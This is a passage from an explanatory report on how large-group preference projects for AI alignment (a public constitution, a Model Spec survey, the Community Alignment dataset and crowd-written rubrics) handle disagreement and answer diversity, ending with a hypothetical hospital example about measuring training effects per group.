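Several projects have collected views from large groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. OpenAI ran its survey about the Model Spec in 2025. Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Hitzig and colleagues released their crowd-written rubrics in 2026.

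| Project | What happened to the disagreement | What changed in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | Resolved: the rules needed broad support | A trained model showed less social bias |
| Model Spec survey, 2025 | Resolved: the changes came from shared preferences | The company planned changes to its written rules, but reported no measured change in a model |
| Community Alignment dataset, 2025 | Preserved: the data keep each person's choices | The collection method changed models in separate experiments |
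| Crowd-written rubrics, 2026 | Both: one version keeps conflicts and the other removes them | Researchers scored existing models but trained none |

In the 2023 project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The researchers left out statements without enough agreement across the participants' opinion groups, then trained one model on the resulting rules and another on rules written by Anthropic. The model with the public's rules showed less bias than the other on nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This difference comes from replacing one resolved list of rules with another, and the researchers didn't train a model that kept the disagreements.

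People may accept how a disagreement is resolved even when their own view loses. In *What are human values* (2024), 500 Americans helped decide which values should guide a chatbot's answers to three divisive prompts, including one about abortion. Afterwards, 89 percent thought the result was fair, even if their own value hadn't been voted the wisest. Their approval doesn't show how a model trained on the result would behave.

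For its 2025 survey, OpenAI had a model use the Model Spec to rank the same answers that participants ranked. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used only preferences that participants shared, and did not ask them to check the final proposals. It says future work could define several default behaviors for people with different values, which would preserve some of the disagreement.

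Hitzig and colleagues' results show that an average can look more representative than it is. Their rubrics matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs, but matched individual people's choices only a little over 60 percent of the time. A model trained on these rubrics would probably be closer to the crowd's average than to what a typical member wanted.

### Drafts that are too similar

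Keeping each person's choices is of little use if the options are all alike. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer everyday questions and found that their English answers nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four answers to the same question, between 60 and 80 percent of the sets contained no answer that reflected traditional values, or none that emphasized security, so someone who wanted such an answer could not vote for one.

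To fix this, they asked a single model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent on average, and the share with at least one answer emphasizing security rose from 30 to 53 percent. They used a similar method to collect Community Alignment.

To test whether this affects training, the researchers tried to teach two Llama models each of four sets of values, using prompts from an older dataset called PRISM. With the usual answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as expected by chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the varied answers, they beat the originals about 70 to 90 percent of the time. A judge model both chose the preferred answers and scored the results. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn different values from varied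 answers, but not that people were happier with the resulting models.

The hospital should therefore have the assistant write short, medium and full drafts for each message before it collects votes for training. It should also set aside some messages and have patients, nurses and doctors independently label the assistant's replies to them before and after training. Suppose the overall pass rate stays at 60 percent, but the patients' and nurses' rates rise from 60 to 75 percent while the doctors' rate falls from 60 to 30. The separate rates would show that training had favored patients and nurses over doctors, even though the hospital kept everyone's votes.
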